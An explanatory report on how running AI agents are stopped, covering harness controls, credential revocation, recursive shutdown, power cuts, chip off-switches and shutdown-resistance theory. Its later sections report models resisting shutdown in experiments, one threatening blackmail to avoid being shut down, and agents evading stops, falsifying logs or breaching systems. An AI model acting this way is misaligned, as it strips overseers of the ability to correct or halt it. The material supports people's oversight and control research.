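The protection should be independent of the main controller. If the reactor's ordinary controls and its automatic shutdown share a temperature sensor that sticks at 150°C, neither will respond when the reactor overheats. The IEC standard therefore calls for enough separation to keep a fault in the ordinary controls from disabling the safety system. It also normally requires a manual stop that works without the logic unit.

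A human operator is a weak backup. HSE typically assumes that an operator will fail to take the right action one time in ten, even in a well-designed system. Exceptional care over alarms and training may reduce this to one in a hundred. Two protections that each fail one time in ten will both fail one time in a hundred if they are independent, but they can fail together much more often if they depend on the same sensor.

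Independence also matters when someone attacks the protection itself. Perez describes how investigators found malicious software, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017. Its makers built it to reprogram the controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe state. The plant's staff discovered it only because it accidentally caused a shutdown.

Protective equipment needs regular tests because it spends most of its life doing nothing. A shutdown valve can stick open for years without anyone noticing. If such faults occur at a steady low rate, the average chance that the valve fails when needed is roughly:

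chance of failure = yearly fault rate × years between tests ÷ 2

A valve that sticks once in 50 years on average has about a 1% chance of failing when needed if it is tested every year, and about a 5% chance if it is tested every five years. Under HSE's *Discipline guidance*, hazardous sites' safety reports should give the test frequency and explain how the operator chose it. By the same reasoning, a company that never tests its AI agents' kill switch has little basis for relying on it.

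A system must stay safe after it stops. In July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The engineer applied too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. As Perez recounts, a fire broke out in the locomotive that night, and firefighters shut the engine down in line with the railway's instructions. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died. Canada and the United States then issued emergency orders on how to secure parked trains.

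### When stopping immediately is not the rule

On current British trains, pulling the passenger alarm at a platform applies the brakes. Between stations, the alarm only alerts the driver, who can carry on to the next platform, where people can get out safely. This works less well if passengers think nobody has heard them. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station in London. Passengers pulled the alarm but saw little response and could not open the doors. About thirteen climbed out onto the track.

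Aviation regulators also let flights already under way finish safely. In March 2019, after two fatal crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) immediately grounded the Boeing 737 MAX but let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing. It acted within days of the second crash, before anyone had established the cause, and set no date for the aircraft's return. In November 2020, it lifted the ban but required specified corrections to each aircraft before it flew again. The FAA therefore acted on much weaker evidence when it grounded the aircraft than it required to return them to service, which is sensible when restarting too soon could kill people and an unnecessary stop costs money.

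### How far the comparison with AI holds

Perez compares four types of stop, each of which makes different demands on the people involved.

| Type of stop | Example | Who may stop it | What justifies stopping | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Escalator | Anyone present | A visible danger | Someone has to press the button |
| Sequenced | Process plant | Qualified operators and regulators, sometimes through courts | Limits set in advance | An abrupt stop can cause harm |
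| Networked | Railway | Drivers and controllers, with passengers able to raise the alarm | Rules for each role | Stopping one train affects others |
| Agentic | AI agent | Developer, operator and infrastructure provider, each for its own part | Largely the company's own judgement | Stopping one part may leave others running, and the agent may work around the stop |

The comparison with a process plant holds for the work a halted agent leaves behind. Perez points out that the agent may already have scheduled tasks and sent instructions, which someone then has to close one by one.

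In 1898, London's Metropolitan Railway required a guard whose train had stopped on the line to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and lay small explosive charges on the rails. A driver who set one off had to stop and, if no further signal came, assume there was danger. Similarly, an operator could have an AI agent pause whenever it loses contact with its monitor, though someone would still have to cancel any pending deletions.

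But a railway has a control room, and many AI agents have no equivalent. In the PocketOS case, each of the four companies involved could stop only part of the activity. Whether control is divided this way depends on how a company sets up its agents, although Perez treats the division as typical. A company that runs its own model on its own servers, with access only to its own files, can define and test a shutdown sequence, much as a plant operator can.

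Perez's other main distinction is that an agent may act against its own stop. Only momentum keeps a braking train moving, but a sufficiently capable agent could work out how the stop operates and avoid it, or falsify the records that would justify using it. Triton shows that plants already have to protect their safety systems from deliberate interference, but that interference came from people outside the plant, whereas with an agent it could come from the system the operator is trying to stop.

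The older rules also developed around machines with one job. A reactor's safe temperature stays the same as long as the process does. A general-purpose agent may tidy files in the morning and pay invoices in the afternoon, and the margin for correcting a mistake can be 30 minutes in one task and zero in the other. Setting limits for each kind of action therefore makes more sense than looking for one limit that covers everything the agent does.

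## How is a running AI agent brought to a stop?

The language model at the centre of an agent only produces text. Other software turns that text into actions, such as paying a bill or deleting a file. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, calls this software the harness. Suppose a company has an agent pay its suppliers. The model reads an invoice and outputs a request to pay $8,000. The harness checks whether the agent is allowed to make the payment, sends the instruction to the bank with the company's access token, and returns the bank's reply to the model. The model then outputs its next request, and the cycle repeats until the task ends.

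The company can therefore stop the agent without changing the model. If the harness stops passing on the model's requests, nothing will happen at the bank, even if the model keeps producing them. But this works only if the agent cannot alter the harness. An agent that can run commands on the same computer could change the harness's settings or start a second copy without the checks. The controls therefore belong on a separate machine or at the bank, where the agent's tools cannot reach them.

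Many agents seem to lack such controls. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm, and found no stop in about 80% of them. Where a stop had been possible but nobody made one, agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means. In cases of informational or economic harm, the usual gap was legal or institutional.

### An orderly stop, step by step

Suppose the payment agent has started two sub-agents, which are agents that work for it. One reads invoices and adds them to a queue, and the other pays them. The bank holds each payment for 15 minutes before sending it. At 3 p.m. the second sub-agent tells the bank to pay $8,000. Moments later, before the bank replies, an employee notices that the agent has been accepting forged invoices.

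| Step | What the operator does | What remains if the operator skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse new tasks | Closes the invoice queue and cancels any schedule that starts the agent | New invoices keep arriving, and the schedule may start a fresh agent later |
| Block tool calls | Sets the harness to reject every request | The agents keep paying invoices during the rest of the shutdown |
| Revoke credentials | Cancels the agent's access tokens at the bank and elsewhere | A script the agent wrote earlier can still pay without using the harness |
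| Stop the sub-agents | Ends both sub-agents, then the main agent | A sub-agent keeps running unsupervised, and can act again if someone lifts the block |
| Complete or reverse the payment | Checks the invoice, then lets the $8,000 go or cancels it | The bank sends the money at 3.15 even if the invoice is forged |
| Preserve the logs | Copies the records to storage the agent cannot change | Nobody can tell which earlier payments went to forgers |
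| Verify that nothing still runs | Looks for active programs, scheduled jobs and new bank activity | The operator discovers a missed program only when it acts |

Blocking the tool calls and revoking the credentials provide most of the protection. If these take ten seconds and the full sequence takes 20 minutes, the margin formula should use ten seconds as the stopping time, because the agent can make no new payments after that. Someone also has to deal with the $8,000 by 3.15, so the operator may need to take that step earlier than the table suggests.

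Revoking an agent's credentials can hinder the repair. If the company can reach the bank's payment system only through the agent's token, revoking it also leaves the company unable to cancel the $8,000 payment. The operator therefore needs a separate login that the agent has never had.

Stopping an agent also requires knowing which credentials it holds. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a token it had found on the user's machine, so a list of tokens issued to the agent would not have included it. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), notes that agents have acquired and used accounts unknown to their operators. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a kill switch that halts an agent and blocks its credentials. The company told Axios that the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but it is hard to see how that could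 cover a token nobody has registered. A safer method is to have the bank cancel every token on the operator's account and issue new ones to the programs that still need them, although this interrupts those programs too.

Some records exist only in a running program's memory and disappear when the program ends. The operator should copy these before stopping the sub-agents, unless the delay is itself dangerous. If the record of the $8,000 instruction is lost, a restarted agent might make a second mistake by paying the invoice again, because the bank's reply never reached the agent's files and they would still show the invoice as unpaid. None of the forty governance instruments that Perez surveyed fully specifies what an operator must preserve after a stop.

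The best evidence for the final check comes from outside the agent, such as the bank's list of payments and the model developer's record of requests. The agent's own logs are weaker evidence because a faulty agent may have written them incorrectly and a deceptive one may have falsified them. The check also has to last long enough to catch the agent's scheduled jobs, since ten minutes without activity show little if one of those jobs runs every hour.

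### Recursive shutdown, time limits and resource caps

Two sub-agents are easy to find and stop, but a larger system may have sub-agents that start their own sub-agents. In a recursive shutdown, each agent passes the stop order to the agents it started, waits for them to confirm that they have stopped, and then stops itself. The operator must first block the whole system from starting new agents, because otherwise an agent may treat a stopped sub-agent as a failure and replace it.

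Suppose every agent starts three others, down to three levels below the main agent. That makes 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 agents. If each one stops correctly 99% of the time, and failures are independent, the chance that all 40 stop is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%, so about one shutdown in three would leave at least one agent running. More agents could keep running if one near the top fails to pass on the stop order. Each of the main agent's three sub-agents has 12 agents below it, so one such failure could leave 13 running. The harness can make shutdown more reliable by keeping a register of every agent it starts, so that the operator can stop each one directly.

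A time-limited agent stops without an order because its permission to act expires at a set time unless something outside the agent renews it. The limit therefore works even when the operator has lost contact with the agent or doesn't know it exists. A longer limit lets the agent do more after the operator stops renewing its permission. An agent that makes an $8,000 payment every 20 seconds could make 30 more payments, worth $240,000, under a ten-minute limit, but only three, worth $24,000, under a one-minute limit. However, with the one-minute limit, any fault that interrupts renewals for more than a minute would halt every agent, including those working properly.

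For a time limit to be safe, a sub-agent's permission to run should never outlast that of the agent that started it. Otherwise, the sub-agent could keep working after that agent has stopped. The harness should also refuse to start a task that the agent cannot finish before the limit, because stopping partway could leave a payment half-finished.

A resource cap restricts the money, computing time or sub-agents an agent can use. It limits the damage even if nobody notices a fault. With a daily cap of $50,000, the payment agent could make six payments of $8,000 before the bank refused the seventh. The cap has to cover the whole system, because 40 agents with separate caps of $50,000 could spend $2 million a day. A cap on the number of agents also makes a complete shutdown more likely. If each agent stops with the same 99% reliability, having ten agents instead of 40 raises the chance that all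 of them stop from 67% to 90%.

How far these controls reach depends on who runs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent, shared environments in which several organisations follow agreed rules, and the open internet, which has no central authority. In the first case, the organisation can stop every agent itself. But if the payment agent has asked a supplier's agent to issue a new invoice, the company can stop its own agent but not the supplier's. The company can still set a time limit on any credential it gives the supplier's agent, and it can refuse that agent's requests.

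### From the application to the data centre

An operator may be unable or unwilling to stop its agent, so other companies' controls matter too. Feldgoise and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describe kill switches at several levels, from the software that lets a system act to the hardware it runs on. They call whoever has technical control at a given level the "intervention owner", who may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. The speeds in the table are rough estimates that exclude the time taken to decide to act.

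| Level | Who controls it | How fast it acts | What else it disrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | The operator, or the company that supplies the harness | Seconds, if the control already exists | The agent's other tasks |
| Model access | The developer, or a cloud company that hosts the model | Seconds for one account, longer for a whole model | Everyone who uses the same account or model |
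| Network | Hosting companies and internet providers | Seconds for one address, much longer if many companies must act | Other services on the same addresses or connections |
| Chip | The data centre's operator, or the issuer of licences under proposed designs | Seconds to disconnect a chip, up to days for a licence to run out | Other work on the same chips |
| Data centre | The facility's operator, while the utility controls only the grid supply | Minutes with the operator's help, far longer through a court | Every customer in the building |

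Every level allows narrow and broad stops. A network provider, for example, can block one address or cut off many. The right choice depends on the incident. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that if a criminal is using a commercial model, it may be enough to restrict that user's access, filter their internet address or block the harness. An agent that has escaped without the deploying company's knowledge may require a combination of broader stops, which take more coordination. They advise whoever orders a stop to establish where the incident is coming from, who controls the mechanism and how to reach them, and how to verify that the stop has worked. Having to find the owner's emergency phone number during an incident adds to the time it takes to stop the agent.

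Cutting off access to a model can disrupt everyone who uses it, as happened when Anthropic withdrew two models from all users in June 2026. The company had 90 minutes to take the public model down, according to an Axios report that Perez cites. That model was not available worldwide again until 1 July, 19 days later. Suspending one customer's account would have caused far less disruption, but it would not have met the government's order to bar all foreign nationals.

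Network stops are useful when nobody knows where an agent is running. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents compromised Hugging Face's systems. Perez notes that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Blocking an agent can protect the target, but it doesn't shut the agent down, so the agent may attack somebody else. Cutting an agent off from the whole internet is harder. Colgan and colleagues point out that this requires reaching many private companies, and a single missed connection can defeat the effort.

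### Cutting the power

Colgan and colleagues set out six responses in order of escalation: monitoring, voluntary disconnection from the network, shutdown of the model by its developer, shutdown of the facility by its operator, compelled disconnection from the network, and cutting the facility's grid power. Cutting the power comes last because it is the least precise and most costly. It becomes relevant only if the other responses fail, for example because the developer refuses to act or because nobody can agree quickly enough that the system is out of control.

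They illustrate this with a hypothetical agent. A mid-sized firm licenses a powerful model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations, and runs it in rented space in a data centre. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and creates so many new credentials that nobody has a complete list. It sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing. The licence gives the original developer no control over the adapted agent. In a case like this, the hardware is in a known building and no developer can shut the software down, so people might want to cut the power.

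Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) concludes that US authorities could not quickly and legally stop a running AI agent by cutting its power. Grid rules do not provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site because of what its computers are doing. If the companies involved will not act voluntarily, the realistic route is a court order, which could take long enough for the agent to copy itself elsewhere.

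Even a quick order might not stop the computers. Data centres have batteries and generators so that they can keep running when the grid fails. Colgan and colleagues refer to two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, has recorded several large transfers to backup power:

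- On 10 July 2024 and again on 17 February 2025, sudden transfers in the area served by the utility Dominion took about 1,500 megawatts off the grid.
- On 22 July 2026, a high-voltage line in northern Virginia failed. Data centres using about 3,800 megawatts disconnected and switched to backup generation.

The data centres left the grid in July 2026 because their own protective equipment reacted to a brief disturbance, not because anyone ordered it. But the event shows that cutting grid power might achieve little, because the equipment that protects customers from a power failure would also protect a rogue agent from a deliberate cut. It also suggests that the grid could cope with losing one data centre. PJM saw large swings in voltage and frequency but no significant effect on reliability, and it brought supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes. A 100-megawatt data centre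 would be about one thirty-eighth of the load lost in July.

The federal government has emergency powers over electricity, but it has used them to protect the power supply rather than to stop AI systems. During a heat wave in July 2026, the Department of Energy let grid operators direct large users to switch to their own generators, as Spotlight PA (2026) reported. According to S&P Global, the order for PJM covered data centres with backup generation and was a last resort to prevent outages for homes and other customers. Such an order frees up grid electricity by moving data centres onto their own supply, and is designed to let them keep computing.

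Some data centres barely depend on the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 projects, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity, that would use on-site power as their main supply. One small off-grid centre in Virginia lost its gas turbines for 24 hours in July 2026 and ran on diesel generators instead. A fault that becomes irreversible within minutes would do so long before such a site ran out of power.

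A complete power cut therefore needs someone inside the building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes an emergency shutdown as unplugging a data centre from both its primary and its backup supply. This would also halt any unrelated computing in the same building, which is a reason to house AI chips separately. Unplugging only certain chips or servers would be less disruptive, and inspectors could confirm it with cameras or a visit. Neither method needs the utility if the facility's operator cooperates. If the operator refuses, a court order against the operator would be more effective than one against the utility, because only the operator can also switch off the generators.

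Cutting the power works better against some AI systems than others. *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that energy matters most where dangerous activity depends on large, concentrated and visible sites, such as those that train the most advanced models, which can be too big to move or hide. Running a finished model takes far less computing, so Colgan and colleagues expect the sites that could host a rogue agent to be smaller, more numerous and harder to see. They accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and order the shutoff.

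### Off-switches built into chips

A chip that stops by itself would avoid some of these problems. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into each AI chip. Every block controls some essential part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data, and allows that work only while it has permission:

1. When the chip is switched on, each block's usage allowance is zero, so the chip cannot compute.
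2. The block generates a random number and sends it to whoever has the power to authorise the chip's use.
3. The authoriser uses a secret key to sign a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature and, if it is genuine, increases its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block halts the part of the chip it controls.

The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old licence. Petrie requires renewal instead of sending an "off" signal because no signal can be relied on to reach chips that are in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet. This applies the principle of a time-limited agent to hardware.

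The large number of blocks is meant to defeat physical tampering. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the parts of the chip that the blocks control. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

The main weakness of this method for stopping a running agent is that it is slow, because a chip keeps working until its allowance runs out. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a network failure does not disable legitimate users before someone can restore the connection. If a licence lasts three days, withholding the next one could take up to three days to stop a chip in constant use, and longer if the chip sits idle, because the allowance falls with use. In the earlier example, the agent overwriting a company's backups would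 reach the last good copy in 300 seconds. Shorter licences would stop chips sooner, but they would turn a brief network failure into a widespread outage.

Restarting a chip would be quicker, because its allowance returns to zero whenever it is switched on. Even a brief loss of power would leave it unable to compute without a new licence. Licensed chips could therefore make a power cut more effective, unless batteries and generators kept the chips running.

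An attacker who destroyed every copy of the keys would permanently disable the chips, and one who stole the keys could authorise unlimited use. Petrie proposes keeping backups in several places, requiring several parties to approve each licence, and using different keys for different batches of chips. The paper leaves open who the authoriser should be.

The design is for future chips. An alternative puts enforcement in a single processor inside a tamper-proof case. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this approach as easier to protect physically but a single point of failure. A version in firmware, the software built into a chip, could come sooner. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) estimated that chips with common security features could support licensing within a year, though attackers with expensive equipment might get around it.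 The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, made a related proposal in 2024. According to Axios, the center believes that countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate so that all such chips carry the mechanism.

Petrie's main goal is to prevent unauthorised use of more than 10,000 chips at a time. This would be valuable against a large, secret training project, but less helpful against a single agent that can run on a few older or unlocked chips.

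### Why downloadable weights defeat a developer's stop

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, stored as files. Anyone who has the files and suitable computers can run the model. When a developer keeps the weights to itself, every agent built on the model has to send requests to servers that the developer or its partners control. Refusing those requests cuts all the agents off from the model at once, even those nobody can locate.

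An agent running on downloaded weights does not depend on the developer to keep running, because it runs on someone else's computers and sends nothing to the developer. The developer can take down the original files, publish a corrected version or withdraw the licence, but none of these stops a copy already running. An off-switch in the software that comes with the weights is also little help, because whoever runs the copy can remove it.

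A developer may be unable to stop an agent even when the model's weights are not public. In the hypothetical case that Colgan and colleagues describe, the developer had licensed the model privately to one firm and had no means of stopping the agent. A licence could require the firm to install a remote cutoff, but the developer would rely on the firm to leave it in place.

A downloaded model still needs a harness, credentials, a network connection, chips and electricity to run as an agent. The payment agent's bank can cancel its token no matter who holds the weights, and the company renting out the computers can switch them off. But nobody can stop every copy from one place any more. If 500 organisations run the model, stopping it may take 500 separate actions, and the developer may not know who all the organisations are.

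Publishing weights is therefore irreversible. If testers find a dangerous fault before release, the developer can withhold them. Once outsiders have downloaded the weights, the developer has no recovery margin left, and a duty to stop the model would have to fall on the organisations that run it or supply the computers it runs on.

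## Will an AI agent let itself be stopped?

The simplest way to stop an agent is to tell it to stop. This takes seconds and needs no list of credentials, but it works only if the agent complies. A control in the harness, at the bank or in the data centre can work without the agent's cooperation.

### Why almost any goal gives a reason to keep running

An agent can resist being stopped even if it has no survival instinct. Suppose the payment agent's only goal is to pay every invoice by 5 p.m. Stopping it at 3 p.m. would leave some invoices unpaid, so actions that keep it running serve that goal better than actions that let the stop happen. The same is true of most other tasks. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a line from co-author Stuart Russell: you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because agents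 with very different goals converge on the same useful steps, such as staying switched on.

The argument is weaker than it sounds. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent may have several goals at once. If the payment agent also aims to do what its operator asks, resisting a stop would advance one goal but defeat the other, so whether it resists depends on how much weight each goal has. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that knowing what most possible goals would lead an agent to do is little help in predicting how a particular agent will behave.

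Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar gave a mathematical version of the argument in 2023. They assumed that training determines an agent's behaviour only in the situations it meets during training. In a new situation, every goal that fits the training is then equally likely. If there are many ways to keep running and only one way to shut down, most of those goals favour running. Thorstad replies that current models apply what they learned in familiar cases to new ones. A model that has learned to stop when told while editing files will probably also do so while paying invoices.

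### The Off-Switch Game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked when an agent would do better to leave its off switch alone. In their game, the agent tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, bypassing the switch; it can propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off; or it can switch itself off.

Suppose the agent estimates an 80% chance that an invoice is genuine. The company gains 10 points if the agent pays a genuine invoice and loses 20 if it pays a forged one. The manager can always tell whether an invoice is genuine.

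| What the agent does | Genuine invoice (80%) | Forged invoice (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays at once | +10 | −20 | +4 |
| Proposes the payment and waits | +10 | 0 | +8 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is worth 4 points more than paying at once because the manager blocks the forgeries. The agent gains from the off switch because it learns something new from the manager's decision. Even if the agent is 99% sure the invoice is genuine, waiting is worth 9.9 points and paying at once 9.7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

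The result can fail if people make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not offer the toddler an off switch. Suppose the manager makes the wrong decision equally often on genuine and forged invoices. The agent that is 80% sure should still wait unless the manager errs more than a third of the time, but the agent that is 99% sure should pay at once if the error rate is above about 2%. An agent that is completely certain expects to learn nothing from the manager, so it should defer only to someone who never errs, even though its certainty may be mistaken.

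Delay can also change the agent's best choice. If it loses 5 points by waiting for the manager, the agent that is 80% sure does better by paying at once. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that an agent may do better by not deferring, even to a perfectly rational person, if each knows things the other does not.

An agent's obedience can therefore leave the person worse off, and anyone who writes a rule on stopping has to accept that. The theorem also concerns an agent that works only for the person's benefit and estimates its own uncertainty honestly. Nobody has shown that today's language models meet either condition.

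### Learning from interruptions

Interruptions can also change what an agent learns. Suppose a company trains the payment agent by rewarding each completed payment, and staff often interrupt it when it handles large invoices. The agent gets no reward for an interrupted payment, so it may learn to avoid large invoices, or to pay them when nobody is on duty.

In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong described learning methods that are safely interruptible, meaning that repeated interruptions do not distort what the agent learns. One way is to score each choice by the best result that could have followed rather than what actually followed, so that an interruption does not change the score. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out, the guarantee covers only some learning algorithms and describes what they learn in the long run. It therefore does not cover every agent a company might deploy.

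### Thornley's theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved that an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and one that prefers the button pressed will try to get it pressed. He also proved that an agent that discriminates well enough between outcomes to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

It is hard to make an agent indifferent to being stopped because the credit it gets for a stop must exactly offset what it loses. Suppose the payment agent will pay ten invoices if left alone and four if someone stops it. Its designers could give it enough credit for a stop to make the two outcomes equal. But if an eleventh invoice arrives, continuing becomes better than being stopped, and the agent again has a reason to prevent a stop. If the designers give too much credit, the agent has a reason to get itself stopped.

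Thorstad's main objection is to Thornley's assumption that the agent does not care whether it has interfered with the button, only about what happens afterwards. A request to stop is evidence that something may be going badly wrong, and ignoring it goes against what someone wants. Thorstad compares an agent that stops when asked to a dog that would like to eat something disgusting but drops it when told. This is a good reply for agents that give weight to people's wishes, but it leaves open whether training reliably produces such agents.

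Thornley's own remedy is to train agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths. The payment agent would prefer paying ten invoices in an hour to paying eight, but would have no preference between working for one hour and working for two. Cullen and colleagues tried this in simple grid games, where an agent collects coins and can press a button to lengthen the game. Thorstad reports that the trained agents collected nearly as many coins as possible whatever the game's length, and showed almost no preference between lengths.

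Thorstad considers the loss too great, because such an agent still picks the short game about half the time even if the long one offers far more coins. But some of that loss is worth accepting for an operator who needs to stop agents, because an agent that prolongs its run whenever it gains by doing so is hard to stop.

### Giving the stop command absolute priority

A designer might instead reward the agent for obeying, but *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows that a long enough list of tasks will outweigh any fixed reward. Suppose each invoice is worth 10 points and obeying a stop command is worth 100. With nine invoices left, the agent earns more by obeying, 100 points to 90, but with eleven left it can earn 110 by ignoring the command.

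An infinite reward fails for a different reason. It makes every option that follows the instruction worth infinity, so the agent cannot tell good work from bad.

The proposed solution is to rank options the way a dictionary orders words. The agent first compares them on whether they follow the instruction to stop or keep running, and compares how well they accomplish the task only to break ties. A stop command then outweighs any number of unpaid invoices, and the agent can still choose the best way to work when nobody has told it to stop. The top priority has to be following the instruction, because an agent that always ranked being off above being on would switch itself off immediately.

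Benavoli and colleagues leave open how to build such an agent. Developers commonly train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. If the training data does not show whether someone had ordered a stop, the model learns to favour stopping or continuing, whichever people chose more often. The mathematics also assumes that someone has already given the command to stop, so it does not rule out an agent that talks its operator out of giving one.

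Giving a stop command absolute priority also assumes that stopping is safe. Benavoli and colleagues compare stopping an agent to switching off an aircraft's autopilot, which is acceptable because a qualified pilot can take over. An agent that stops instantly but leaves a forged invoice in the bank's payment queue has obeyed the command without preventing the harm.

### An agent whose main goal is to be switched off

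Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, proposes making shutdown the AI's main goal and useful work its second choice. The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes. The outer one is as strong as possible, while the inner one is deliberately weak, so that any dangerous ability would be enough to escape it. A simple off button sits just outside the inner sandbox. An AI that can't reach the button does useful work instead, while one capable enough to be dangerous switches itself off. For example, developers could set up a web page that shuts the AI down as soon as anything visits it, so that gaining open access to the internet would end the run.

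Conitzer sets out what a proof of safety would require, and describes the assumptions as strong:

- The developers foresee every dangerous ability when they build the inner sandbox.
- Abilities grow gradually, so the developers test an AI that can reach the button before they create one that can do real damage.
- That AI does press the button, and at once.
- The developers then stop building stronger systems.

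The last of these may be the hardest to rely on. A company whose product kept switching itself off would be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again. Conitzer also worries that people could come to depend on an AI that later works out how to reach the button.

The safety valve triggers when an agent gains a dangerous ability, not when the recovery margin shrinks. An agent that deletes the wrong contract has gained no new ability, so it would not trigger the valve.

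### Experiments on earlier models

In the best-known experiment, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models from 2025 and earlier a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer later problems anyway. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

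The prompts in those runs did not include an instruction to allow the shutdown. When the user's message included one, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%. Benavoli and colleagues note that most models resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Developers intend the opposite, because the system prompt is supposed to take precedence.

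Some of the resistance may have come from confusion. It disappeared when researchers at Google DeepMind told three models exactly how to let the shutdown happen. It also disappeared when they explained that the model would be wiped and replaced by a more capable one, which is hard to reconcile with a drive for self-preservation. Thorstad adds that the experiment used a single task in which continuing did no real harm.

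Another well-known test placed models in an invented company. Claude 4 read emails showing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the evidence for self-preservation as positive but weak. It notes that the model could keep pursuing its goal only through a harmful act, so the result may reflect problem-solving rather than a wish to survive. Artificial settings can also understate the danger, and the researchers who ran the test thought their figures might be lower than the rate in real use.

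*The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in less dramatic situations. Its benchmark, IMPRESS, contains realistic workplace scenarios in which nobody asks for anything harmful and a safe option is always available. In one, an assistant in an overcrowded hospital could speed up its work by sending patient records to an outside service. When faced with a shutdown or new restrictions, 21 agents took a risky action 15.8% of the time, below the average of 20.9% across all types of scenario. The rate was highest, at 26.0%, when agents were tempted to take a shortcut.

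The 15.8% rate covers deception, privacy violations and other risky acts by agents under threat of a shutdown or restriction, so it does not measure how often agents refused to stop. The comparison with shortcuts suggests that the threat of shutdown was not an especially strong cause of bad behaviour.

### Tests on models from 2026

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, measured compliance more directly. They inserted a request to stop into records of partly finished programming work and observed what the model did next. It could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature showing that the request came from its real operator. They tested seven models, using six wordings of the request at ten points in each of 150 tasks or sessions, for a total of 63,000 tests. The table gives the percentage of requests that the models did not comply with. Terminal-Bench is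 a set of command-line tasks, and the developer sessions are recordings of real work.

| Model | Terminal-Bench, with signature check | Terminal-Bench, without it | Developer sessions, with signature check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7 | 47.5 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9 | 29.1 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3 | 3.7 | 0 |
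| Fable 5 | 0.0 | 23.0 | 0 |

The best models almost always stopped when they had a way to check the request to stop. Anthropic's Fable 5 carried on in nearly a quarter of the Terminal-Bench tests when it had no way to check. Carrying on is not necessarily a fault, since a model that stops for any request will also stop for an impostor's.

Doubt about who sent the request does not explain all the failures. In the developer sessions, 61% of failures came after the model had checked the signature and learned that it was genuine. In one test, Kimi K3 confirmed the request but still postponed stopping because its work was "complete and unsubmitted". Other failures look like simple mistakes. In 18.5% of the developer-session failures whose reasons were labelled, the model agreed to stop but selected the option to postpone.

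The wording of the stop request made a large difference. On Terminal-Bench, models carried on after 31.1% of unsigned requests that cited a nearly exhausted budget, but after only 3.1% of unsigned requests saying that a human overseer had ordered an emergency halt. Kimi K3 took one budget warning as a reason to finish quickly.

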